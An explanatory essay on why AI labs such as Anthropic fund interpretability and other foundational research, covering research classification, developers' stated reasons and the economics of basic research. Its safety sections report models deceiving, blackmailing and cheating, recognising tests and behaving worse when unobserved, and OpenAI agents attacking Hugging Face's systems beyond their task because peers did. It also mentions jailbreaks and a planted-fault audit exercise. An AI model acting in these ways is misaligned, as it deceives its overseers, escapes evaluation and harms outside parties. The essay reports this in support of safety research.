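# Why AI labs do foundational research without near-term products

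## What counts as foundational research at an AI lab?

An AI lab is an organisation that builds or studies large machine-learning models. The best-known labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are businesses or parts of businesses that sell access to their models. They also pay for foundational research, which seeks general understanding of AI systems and is not planned around a product expected soon. Researchers study what happens inside a trained model, why training works as well as it does, how to be sure that a very capable system will do what people intend, and whether such a system could have interests that matter morally.

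How an AI model works is a research question because nobody writes the finished model. Engineers write a conventional program instruction by instruction and can read it back. For a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, developers instead design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers (the weights) until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. By September 2026, every frontier lab had a team whose job was to work out what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

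### Four lines of work

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies how a model solves a whole class of problems rather than why it gave one particular answer. For example, Sharkey and colleagues recount that a small network had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method built on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

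The theory of deep learning studies the training process itself. For example, researchers study whether they can work out good training settings for a huge network by testing a small one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing about training is hidden, since every number it produces can be recorded. In its simplest form, each step follows the rule θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is all the weights, L measures how badly the network is doing on its data, ∇L gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training is hard to understand because billions of weights interact with one another and with data that nobody can characterise simply. Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts coarse averages rather than every detail, much as physicists describe a gas without following each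 molecule. They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

Alignment theory is the study of what could make an AI system act as people intend, and whether anyone could know in advance that it will. Its hardest question concerns untested situations. Singh explains in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. She gives the example of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before they deploy a system.

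Research on model welfare is the furthest from anything a customer would buy. Its central question is how to determine when, or if, an AI system's welfare deserves moral consideration. Anthropic announced a programme on it in *Exploring model welfare* (2025) and conceded that scientists do not agree on whether AI systems could be conscious or on how to approach the problem. The company had earlier hired Kyle Fish as its first full-time employee on the subject, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. The programme also covers practical, low-cost steps that a developer might take while the question remains open.

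### The tools of interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer holds as the model processes text. Each position in the list is called a "neuron". Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, rather than to one thing as researchers once hoped, so researchers now look for features, which are patterns spread over many neurons that correspond to a concept. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mean little until they combine. The network holds more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, which is called superposition.

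A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to undo the packing. It approximates each list of activations, x, as a sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ. Each d is a fixed pattern, the candidate feature, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes the sum to match x closely while pushing most of the f's to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. Anthropic calls the general technique dictionary learning, and the d's are the dictionary. The features have no labels, so someone has to look at the passages where a feature is active, guess what it stands for and then test the guess.

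To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a concept, gathers examples with and without it, and fits a simple formula, w·x + b, to the model's activations so that the result is positive for one group and negative for the other. Probes take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that they detect only correlations. A successful probe shows that information about the concept is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

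Steering helps close that gap. While the model is running, the researcher adds a multiple of a pattern d to the activations x, replacing them with x + αd, and watches the output. If turning a feature up or down changes the model's behaviour as its label predicts, that is causal evidence for the label.

### Purpose decides the class

Is any of this basic research? The usual authority is the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose Frascati Manual sets the rules that countries follow when they count spending on research and development. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) has three main classes:

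- **Basic research** is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
- **Applied research** is also original investigation in search of new knowledge, but "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective".
- **Experimental development** draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

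The OECD divides basic research into two kinds. Researchers do pure basic research to advance knowledge, without seeking economic or social benefits or trying to get the results applied. They do oriented basic research because they expect it to yield a broad base of knowledge for solving problems they already recognise or expect.

Basic, oriented and applied research differ in the expected use of their results. It also helps to ask how soon a project is likely to lead to something applicable and how wide the range of possible applications is. The method does not matter, so the same experiment can fall into different classes. Suppose researchers record a model's activations while it reads thousands of true and false sentences, and fit a probe that tells the two apart. The work is basic if they want to know whether language models represent truth in some general way, and oriented if they also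 expect the answer to help with dishonest models one day. It is applied if they run the same experiment because they need an alarm for a chatbot's false statements by the spring.

By these definitions, most foundational research at AI labs is oriented basic research. Little of it is pure, since the labs nearly always name a problem they hope it will help solve. Such work is not unusual in business. The OECD recognizes that firms do basic research without expecting commercial applications in the short term. Its *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002) gave the example of fuel cells, which firms were researching to prepare for the next generation of technology.

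Research can have a practical aim without leading to a product. A probe that a lab builds to catch one kind of deception in its own models counts as applied research because it has a specific practical aim, but no customer will ever buy it. Research with no product in view therefore includes some applied research as well as basic research. Some projects also pursue both understanding and use, which the political scientist Donald Stokes called use-inspired basic research, and the OECD accepts that some projects fit more than one of its categories.

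People disagree about whether a given project is foundational, and funding can depend on the answer. The sociologist Hoffman spent three years observing two neighbouring AI labs at an American university for *Thinking science with thinking machines* (2015). One researcher had worked on a planning system for the Air Force, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He considered the work discovery-driven and quite basic, but DARPA's reviewers judged it too applied and cut the funding. The head of the neighbouring lab complained that reviewers called his proposals "really applied" when he thought them wildly conceptual.

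Calvert (2004) interviewed scientists and policy-makers in Britain and the United States for *The Idea of 'Basic Research' in Language and Practice* and found six definitions of basic research in use. Some of the people she interviewed chose the word to suit the listener. Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006) quotes one scientist who used the word "basic" early in any conversation with a company, to discourage it from expecting a patent. Officials had reclassified nuclear fusion from applied to basic research, and one of them explained that the new label could delay demands for results.

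Hoffman concludes that no version of the boundary is correct everywhere and that scientists make it real in the course of their work. That seems right about the label but too strong about the research itself, because the two teams with the truth probe would do different things next. One would try other models and other kinds of sentence, while the other would try to lower the rate of false alarms. Still, the evidence is a reason for caution whenever a lab, or a critic of one, calls a project "fundamental", since the choice of word may depend as much on the audience as on the research.

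### Motive, reason, incentive, effect

"Expected use" also leaves open whose expectation counts. A researcher, the executive who approves the budget and the investor behind the executive can expect quite different things from the same project. Motive, reason, incentive and effect are easy to confuse here. The motive is what moves the researcher to do the work. The reason is what somebody tells other people in its favour. The incentive is the gain that explains why anyone funds it. The effect is whatever the work brings about, foreseen or not.

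Anthropic's dictionary-learning project produced the paper *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. Its best-known figure is Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, whom chief executive Amodei credits as one of the first to try to open the black box systematically. Olah said in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* that the questions driving his research include "What are the algorithms that are embedded in these models?" Taken at face value, this is a wish to know how something works, which would make his motive at least partly epistemic. But he was also giving a journalist a reason for his work, and he went straight on to what AI companies might be able to do with the answers, so the remark is only indirect evidence of his motive, as evidence about motives nearly always is.

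Anthropic's official reason for interpretability research is safety. Axios quotes the company describing its interpretability team's goal as understanding how language models work "as a foundation for AI safety and positive outcomes". *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Astral Codex Ten's lay account of the 2023 paper, explains that it would be good to look inside an AI and see whether it is doing the task or only tricking people into thinking so. This reason may be sound, and everyone at Anthropic may believe it, but it may not fully explain the budget.

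Fortune (2025) reported that later interpretability work at Anthropic might lead to better guardrails and fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A company that sells a chatbot would profit from both, whatever its researchers care about, so it has a commercial incentive to do this research. This inference from the company's position does not establish why anyone at Anthropic chose to pursue the work.

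Dictionary learning is already in wide use among researchers. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of Anthropic, treat it as one of the field's main methods. It is harder to say how much Anthropic's project contributed to this, because other groups were publishing on the same technique at about the same time. The safety argument for such research is that it will lead to safer models, and a method can spread among researchers without having that effect.

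Keeping the four separate helps prevent some easy mistakes. A project's profits do not show that its researchers wanted money, a company's potential gain does not show that its stated reason was insincere, and a good outcome does not show that anyone planned it.

### Who does the work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are product companies with research teams. The people who study the models work for the firm that sells them.

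Neolabs are recent companies that investors fund to do long-term research before they have a product or revenue. Ben Spector, a co-founder of one called Flapping Airplanes, went to investors without a product idea, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*; one of his early interests is training models on less data. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, has described his plan as investigating some promising ideas. Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years, fewer than 35 per cent of which had released anything commercial. Thinking Machines Lab is among those that have, with a platform for customising models.

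Work at a neolab is not automatically foundational. Training on less data is a practical aim, even if revenue is far off, and Safe Superintelligence says it has one product, a safe superintelligence. Investors have begun to ask about founders' motives. Mint quotes one of Spector's backers, who wants to know whether a founder is after money or impact and does not mention curiosity.

Nonprofits such as the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence have no shareholders to repay. Much of the theory of deep learning comes from universities; for example, most of the affiliations Simon and colleagues list are academic. AI labs, nonprofits and universities often work on the same research together. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assembled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The review's co-authors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability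 start-up Goodfire, several nonprofits, and universities including MIT and Harvard.

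## What reasons do AI developers give?

AI developers have published a good deal about why they pay for research with no product in view. Their reasons fall into five types:

- Models that nobody understands could cause harm that nobody foresees, and looking inside them could help prevent it.
- What researchers learn from today's models will still be useful when the models have changed.
- Customers will pay for a model whose decisions somebody can explain.
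- Other sciences, such as biology, can learn from what researchers find inside models.
- People deserve to understand what they build.

Four of the five reasons appear in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. He mostly assumes the other reason, that knowledge carries over to later models.

### Preventing harm from opaque models

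The safety argument starts from the fact that developers cannot interpret the models they train, so they cannot predict what a model will do in every situation. Testing only partly makes up for this, because a model that had learned to deceive people might well deceive the testers too. Amodei compares testing for deception to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable.

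He applies similar reasoning to misuse. Developers put filters on their models to stop them from helping with things like biological weapons, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the filters. Developers learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

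In April 2025 Amodei thought the evidence for the worst risks was thin. Experiments had shown models lying, but under somewhat artificial training, and nobody had caught a model seeking power in ordinary use. He saw this as another reason to pursue interpretability, because he thought looking inside models was the most likely way to get conclusive evidence. By January 2026 he had more evidence. *The Adolescence of Technology* lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that developers had seen, and reports that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release tests as tests. The company's interpretability team also altered the internal state of a test model to make it "think" that nobody was evaluating it, and the model behaved worse. That result supports the safety argument better than any analogy does, because ordinary testing could not easily have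 produced it.

Investigators can sometimes detect misbehavior without such tools, by reading what a model writes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Axios quotes one agent's plain-English reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. The tools matter most when a model's written reasoning differs from its underlying computation. Google DeepMind says its tools are meant to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was getting really hard and that auditors would need new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

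The neolab Safe Superintelligence will have nothing to sell unless its research produces a safe system, so its safety and commercial reasons for doing that research are the same.

The value of interpretability depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are already largely sufficient, and interpretability adds little. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic thought interpretability was its most promising approach at the harder end of this range. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and research can only provide evidence for stopping development. A model could pass even very hard tests in either the optimistic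 scenario or one of the most pessimistic ones. Anthropic thought that telling these apart would be nearly impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

The safety argument can therefore hold even if interpretability will probably fail. Anthropic called interpretability "a big, risky bet". The argument depends on the harder worlds being reasonably likely and the tools having a fair chance of working in them.

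Amodei asks what anyone would do with a complete map of a model's concepts, and concedes that "There's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value." He offers one experiment as a step towards closing it. A red team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model, and several blue teams tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. So the tools can help people who already know that there is a fault to find. The experiment doesn't show whether the teams needed the tools, or whether the tools would turn up a fault that nobody had planted.

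Showing that a model is safe is harder than finding something wrong with it. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, while Amodei suspected that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the search had covered about 3 per cent at most. Researchers might happen on a dangerous pattern in such a limited search, but they could not conclude from it that none exists. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, hoped eventually to support claims such as "a model will never lie". He thought a complete set of features might give researchers a way to do so, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

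Amodei also described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, in which researchers need to understand models before they become too powerful. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's internal goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 was more ambitious than his bet. If powerful AI arrived that early, he could win the bet and still have the tools too late. He hoped that export controls on chips to China would give democratic countries an extra year or two to use for interpretability, but the gap between his dates for powerful AI and the MRI is at least three years. He added that partial progress also helps, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more.

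In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists interpretability among the things he wanted the extra time for.

### Knowledge that outlasts today's models

Ambitious interpretability is the programme of fully understanding how neural networks work. Part of the case for it is that a tool that works on this year's model may fail on next year's. Its advocates give two reasons for seeking full understanding even though less ambitious methods would produce useful results sooner.

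One reason is diagnosis. Two explanations of a model, such as that it is honest or that it is scheming, may predict the same outputs, in which case observing the outputs can't show which is right. Programmers face a similar problem when they look for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message reveals only a little, and together they can be misleading. When programmers use a debugger, which lets them inspect the program step by step, they often discover that they were wrong about several things at once.

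The other reason is that foundational knowledge lasts longer. The advanced systems that worry people most will probably differ a great deal from current models, so knowledge that applies only to current models will lose its value. A developer who knows why a safety method works may get some warning before it fails, and has better grounds to expect it to keep working than one who found it by trial and error.

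The obvious objection is that full understanding of a model may be impossible, because the model learns more detail about the world from its training data than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time does not help much, since an answer is certain only if no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. In addition, when researchers switch off one component of a network, others partly take over its function. Researchers could settle for strong but fallible arguments, but it is then unclear how the programme differs from pragmatic interpretability, which chooses its work for its bearing on a specific safety problem. Advocates concede that full understanding may be impossible, but reply that the purpose of research is to take large risks for large benefits. The disagreement may be small in practice, since a sceptic about full understanding can still want some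 of this work funded because it is more likely to apply to future systems.

Knowledge about a model can outlast it only if different models work in similar ways, which Olah calls universality. He compares this to biology, where it would make little sense to study cells in general if every species had cells made of completely different parts. If neural networks share most of their features, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them. If networks share almost none, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah thought some degree of universality was likely, based mostly on evidence from vision models, in which the same features recur.

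Anthropic's published reasons fit together awkwardly. Anthropic justified building frontier models partly by arguing that large models are qualitatively different from small ones, so safety researchers without access to large ones would miss the most important problems. But the more models change as they grow, the less researchers can learn about future models by studying today's. Anthropic published its dictionary-learning paper in 2023, yet in September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to address alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

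These positions are compatible if some things change with scale and others do not. Studying bacteria can teach us a fair amount about how cells copy DNA, but not about grief. Similarly, superposition might carry over from small models to large ones even if a tendency to deceive does not. Anthropic partly addressed this in 2023, when it said it needed large models to learn how safety methods change with scale. Still, nobody can be sure which findings will hold for later models until those models exist, so this reason for funding research depends on a forecast.

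### Commercial advantage

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that interpretability had no commercial value for about the first four years, and that Anthropic had funded it as a "public good". A month later, he wrote in his essay that the company would try to apply it commercially and gain a "unique advantage".

One reason AI developers give for interpretability research is that some customers cannot use a model that nobody can explain. Some firms keep AI out of high-stakes financial work and safety-critical systems because nobody can fully limit its errors, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In mortgage assessment, the law requires explainable decisions, so a model's opacity is also a legal barrier. Better interpretability could open these markets.

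For that to happen, the explanations have to satisfy the people who need them. A list of the features that were active when a model turned down a mortgage application may explain the decision to a researcher, but a regulator might want to know which facts about the applicant counted and whether different facts would have changed the outcome. Customers would also have to prefer an explainable large model to simpler software whose workings anyone can already check. Amodei does not estimate the size of this market.

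Profit can also help spread safety methods. People in AI safety had long argued over whether training on human feedback was "really" safety research, since it also made models more valuable. Anthropic thought it was, and argued that other developers may invest more in safety methods if those methods also make models more useful. This works only while the safer method is also the more profitable one. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the science of steering models had some commercial benefits, but that the race between companies would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks. He concluded that the only solution was legislation.

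### Benefit to other sciences

AI models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but biologists often cannot understand the patterns behind the predictions. Amodei cites papers in which interpretability helped explain these patterns. Interpretability benefits biology if the model has learned structure in nature rather than a shortcut that happens to work on its data, and if researchers can describe that structure in terms biologists can test.

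He also invites neuroscientists into the field, because data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain, and some of the conclusions may apply to brains as well. The conclusions can apply only if brains and networks solve at least some problems in the same way, and there is a little evidence that they do. Neuroscientists had reported neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, popularly called "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, and interpretability researchers found very similar ones in vision models.

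Such research might also help philosophy of mind. Amodei suggests that a model found to be a superficial pattern-matcher would be unlikely to deserve moral consideration, whereas computation like that of an animal's brain might be evidence that it does. Developers cannot rely on asking the model how it is doing, since they might have accidentally trained it to pretend to be fine. The argument depends on the premise that what a system computes bears on whether its welfare matters, which some philosophers would dispute.

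### People deserve to understand what they build

Amodei's essay ends with the claim that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform the economy and people's lives. People could be entitled to this understanding even if it made no model safer and earned nobody any money. Amodei ties the entitlement to the power that AI will have over people, so it resembles a patient's right to know what a treatment involves before agreeing to it. Olah's view is closer to curiosity. He finds neural networks beautiful and thinks they would be worth investigating even if safety concerns were less pressing.

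"We" could mean the few companies that built the models or everyone who will live with the results. Amodei probably means everyone, because elsewhere in the essay he calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such systems work. If so, Anthropic would have to publish what it learned in a form that outsiders could follow.

Someone would also have to specify how much understanding is enough. In a footnote, Amodei lists economies among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, and economies have great power over people's lives. If understanding the general principles is enough for economies, a good theory of deep learning might be enough for AI, without the detailed account of features that Anthropic is trying to build.

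### Where the reasons pull apart

Amodei asks everyone in AI to work on interpretability, but he also tells competitors that Anthropic intends to use it to get ahead of them. If they do not want this to happen, he writes, they should invest more in interpretability themselves. The challenge is coherent, because rivals who respond will add to the safety research, and if none respond, Anthropic keeps the advantage. But the two goals conflict once Anthropic has a finding that is valuable for both, since publishing it would let every developer use it for safety but would weaken Anthropic's commercial advantage.

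In 2023, Anthropic said that it aimed to release a steady stream of safety research but generally did not publish capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This policy does not settle what to do with research that is both, such as an interpretability result that also shows engineers how to make a model more accurate. Keeping capabilities research private also benefits any company with rivals, so an outsider cannot tell from the policy alone whether caution or competition motivates the company.

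Commercial use of interpretability could also directly undermine its use for safety. In another footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training so that they can check the finished model. It gives an independent check only while nobody trains on it. If engineers trained a model until the tools showed no sign of deception, they might have removed the deception or taught the model to hide it. Even repeatedly using the results to adjust the training slowly leaks information about the test, so Amodei advises restraint. But a company that sells explanations wants its models to produce good ones, and the obvious way to get them is to train for them. In January 2026, Amodei described how Anthropic alternates between improving Claude's training and looking inside the model for problems. Anthropic can do this sparingly, but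 each round makes the check less independent.

A safety-minded company may also have a reason to try to lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods and acts responsibly so that other companies adopt the methods and match the conduct. Amodei admits a "real tension", because this strategy works better for a company in the lead, but being ahead also accelerates the field. A footnote adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic has not always put it this way. In a list of complaints reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin says the company had commented "you can't do safety from second place". If the footnote is right, safety gives Anthropic a weaker reason to stay ahead than that comment implies.

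### Who hears which reason

In his public essays, Amodei presents safety as the main reason for this research and spends only a few paragraphs on the others. Research that produces nothing to sell can also help a company hire. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei appeals to recruits with the work itself, mentioning open positions on the interpretability team and promising scientists from other fields rich data, exciting methods and enormous real-world value. He also says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will take an interest in the practice.

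AI developers talk to investors about revenue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, discusses Amodei's call for a slower pace alongside Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public, during which the company claimed a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That figure is the revenue a company could earn if it won every possible customer for everything AI might do, so it can't be used to estimate the value of interpretability. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes an unresolved commercial tension in the timing, since Anthropic had already submitted a draft of its S-1, the document that US regulators require before a share sale.

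The start-up Goodfire makes a different case because interpretability is its business. Whether it will have something to sell depends on whether large language models can be understood deeply. On *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the host asked Goodfire's head, Eric Ho, how possible such understanding was. Ho said that he was "very biased" and thought it "very, very possible".

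Developers can sincerely give different reasons to different audiences, since one finding can make a model safer, attract researchers and open a market. A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of how much each reason matters to it, and thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that it has made some substantial sacrifices, such as delaying its Mythos model. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a way to reduce such sacrifices. If the leading developers slowed down together, Amodei argued, they would gain time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. A company that slowed down alone could lose that advantage.

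## Why would a company pay for research with no product in view?

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson explained why private firms would spend too little on basic research, and three years later Kenneth Arrow generalized the argument. Their papers shaped how economists discussed science policy for decades. Some firms pay for basic research anyway, and economists have suggested several benefits they might get from it. AI labs could get most of these benefits too.

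### Why firms might spend too little

Nelson argued that society should keep spending on research until the money would do more good elsewhere, but that a firm stops earlier because it counts only the benefits it can collect itself. The gap is especially wide for basic research, because the results are often most useful to other researchers, who may work in a different industry.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons to expect too little research: research is risky, a firm can keep only part of the value of what it discovers, and a discovery costs almost nothing to use again.

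A company can insure a factory against fire but not a research project against failure, because a team that gets paid even if it fails has less reason to succeed. A large company can partly solve this by running many small projects at once, so that profits from the successes cover the losses on the failures. Arrow described such a company as its own insurer, but thought this an imperfect solution.

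Economists use the term appropriability for the share of a discovery's value that a firm can keep. It is low for information because information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Anyone who does buy it can copy it cheaply, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents help only up to a point. Arrow gives the example of a firm that runs elaborate tests and discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. The firm might manage to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But if the discovery prompts another inventor to test related metals, he has used the firm's information too and ought to pay for some of it, as should everyone who benefits from what he finds. No patent system could keep track of all the payments owed.

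Because a discovery costs little to reuse, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then the discoverer earns nothing from it. A firm that charges for a discovery or keeps it secret makes money by limiting how many people use it.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be larger for more basic research. When a result is useful only for further research, its value is harder to guess and it is harder to charge for. A firm will probably profit from it only by keeping it from others, which slows down everyone's research. He concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not have to make a profit, would need to fund research.

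People still apply Arrow's argument to AI. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, asks the US government to make interpretability a strategic priority in its research plan. The plan's priorities are meant to favour risky research that industry is unlikely to do because it may bring no immediate commercial return. The memo suggests grants, tax credits and government commitments to buy the results. Yet several AI companies already pay for interpretability research, so either they expect to keep more of its value than Arrow's argument implies, or they get something else from it.

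### One project in numbers

A firm can have good reason to turn down research that would be valuable to society. Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $10m and has a 5 per cent chance of producing a result worth $500m to society. Its expected value to society is 0.05 × $500m = $25m, well above the cost. But if the firm would keep only 20 per cent of that value, its own expected gain is 0.20 × $25m = $5m, so it declines because the project costs more than it expects to gain.

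Now suppose the project also saves the firm $6m in hiring costs, because good researchers want to work at a company that does this kind of research. The firm's expected gain rises to $11m and it accepts. In general, a firm that cares only about expected profit will accept when

p × s × V + B > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the result to society, s is the share that the firm keeps, B is what the firm gains from doing the research whatever the result, and C is what the firm pays.

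| Version of the project | Expected gain to the firm | Cost to the firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | $5m | $10m | Decline |
| Hiring savings of $6m | $11m | $10m | Accept |
| Hiring savings, but rivals would use a successful result to take $40m from the firm | $9m | $10m | Decline |
| Hiring savings, but a successful result pays off only after 15 years, discounted at 10 per cent a year | $7.2m | $10m | Decline |
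| No hiring savings, but a government grant of $6m | $5m | $4m | Accept |

A discovery can fail to earn a firm any money, and can also cost it money by helping a competitor. But researchers often want to publish, so to save on hiring, the firm may have to let its rivals read the results.

The grant is a good deal for the public if the firm would otherwise have declined the research, since $6m of public money secures work with an expected value of $25m. But if the firm would have done the research anyway to save on hiring, the grant produces no additional research. A government that wanted to subsidise interpretability would therefore need to know why companies already do it.

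A large firm that ran 20 independent projects of this kind would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 5 per cent for a single project. But without the hiring savings, it would still lose $5m per project on average, or $100m in all.

Side benefits can also lead a firm to choose the wrong research. Another $10m project might be worth only $12m to society on average but save the firm $9m in hiring costs because it is in a fashionable field. The firm would expect to gain $2.4m + $9m = $11.4m, so it would prefer this project to the original one, which is worth more than twice as much to society.

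In practice, nobody knows that the chance of success is 5 per cent. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, wrote that neither he nor Arrow had properly understood the problem with treating such uncertainty as a set of probabilities. In many cases, people never imagined the path their research would take, so they could not have given it a probability. If so, the formula can help sort out a firm's reasons for funding research but cannot set the budget. The uncertainty also makes the side benefits more important, because a manager can at least estimate this year's hiring costs.

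### What firms can get in return

According to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a reader's summary of a 1990 article by Nathan Rosenberg, he saw basic research as a very long-term investment. Established firms are better able to wait for it to pay off. Small firms with venture capital may also take the risk in the hope of a very large payoff, as in biotechnology. Investors' bets on neolabs follow similar reasoning.

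Nelson thought that the range of a firm's business mattered more than its size alone, because a company with many products is more likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery. He also thought that monopolists might be well placed to hold on to knowledge until it became useful. Arrow was less optimistic about monopolists, because they already have profits to protect. Suppose a monopolist earns $80m and a much cheaper production process would raise this to $100m. The process is worth only $20m to the monopolist, but an outside inventor who licensed it to a competitive industry could collect $100m. However, Arrow's comparison assumes that the inventor can charge for the process, and he accepted that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the value of a discovery.

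Firms can sometimes keep more of the value of their research than Nelson first expected. In 1959 he assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature or a natural phenomenon, but by 2006 he admitted that he had been wrong in practice. American courts had allowed a patent on purified adrenaline, reasoning that adrenaline is never pure in nature, and later patents covered isolated genes. Nelson still thought that patenting science was a bad idea, because some patent holders had used their patents to keep out competing researchers. Even without a patent, a firm that discovers something first may profit from it before its rivals catch up. Amodei's hope that interpretability will give Anthropic a unique advantage depends on either patents or such a head start.

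Some firms do basic research without having planned to. Rosenberg pointed out that companies had made major scientific discoveries, some of which won Nobel Prizes, while working on practical problems. Nelson gives the example of William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. The team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realised that the theory of semiconductors was incomplete and went on to work on it himself, which led to a Nobel Prize. Bell Laboratories could support this work by letting him continue, without having decided in advance to fund it.

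Doing research also helps a firm use other people's research, an ability the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called absorptive capacity. They argued that a firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge only by doing research of its own, so leaks between firms can increase research spending. Suppose outsiders publish results that could be worth $40m to the firm in the example, and having its own researchers raises the share it can use from 10 to 25 per cent. That increase is worth $6m, the same as the hiring savings. At an AI lab, interpretability researchers might be able to tell quickly whether a rival's new method works.

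Scott Stern (2004) found that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom to do science. He compared different job offers made to the same young biologists, because the firms that allow the most science may also hire the ablest people, who can command high pay anywhere, and this would hide the tradeoff. If AI researchers feel the same way, a lab that lets them pursue their own questions recovers part of its research spending through lower salaries.

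### DuPont's pure science

In late 1926 Charles Stine, director of the chemical department at DuPont, asked the company's executive committee to pay for research to discover new scientific facts. According to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*, Stine argued that this would add to the company's prestige, make it easier to recruit chemists with doctorates and strengthen ties with university departments, and added only at the end that something of practical value might come out of it. Distillations' *Nylon*, a magazine history, emphasizes that Stine told the committee it was looking in the wrong place for innovation. The accounts are compatible but differ on how prominent the hope of new products was in his case. Prestige, recruitment and university ties did not depend on any product, so they belong to B in the formula.

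The committee approved a slightly modified version in March 1927. It gave Stine $25,000 a month, told him to hire 25 of the best chemists he could find, and paid for a new laboratory that the chemists nicknamed "Purity Hall". Recruiting was harder than he had expected, because academic chemists doubted that a company would let them do pure research.

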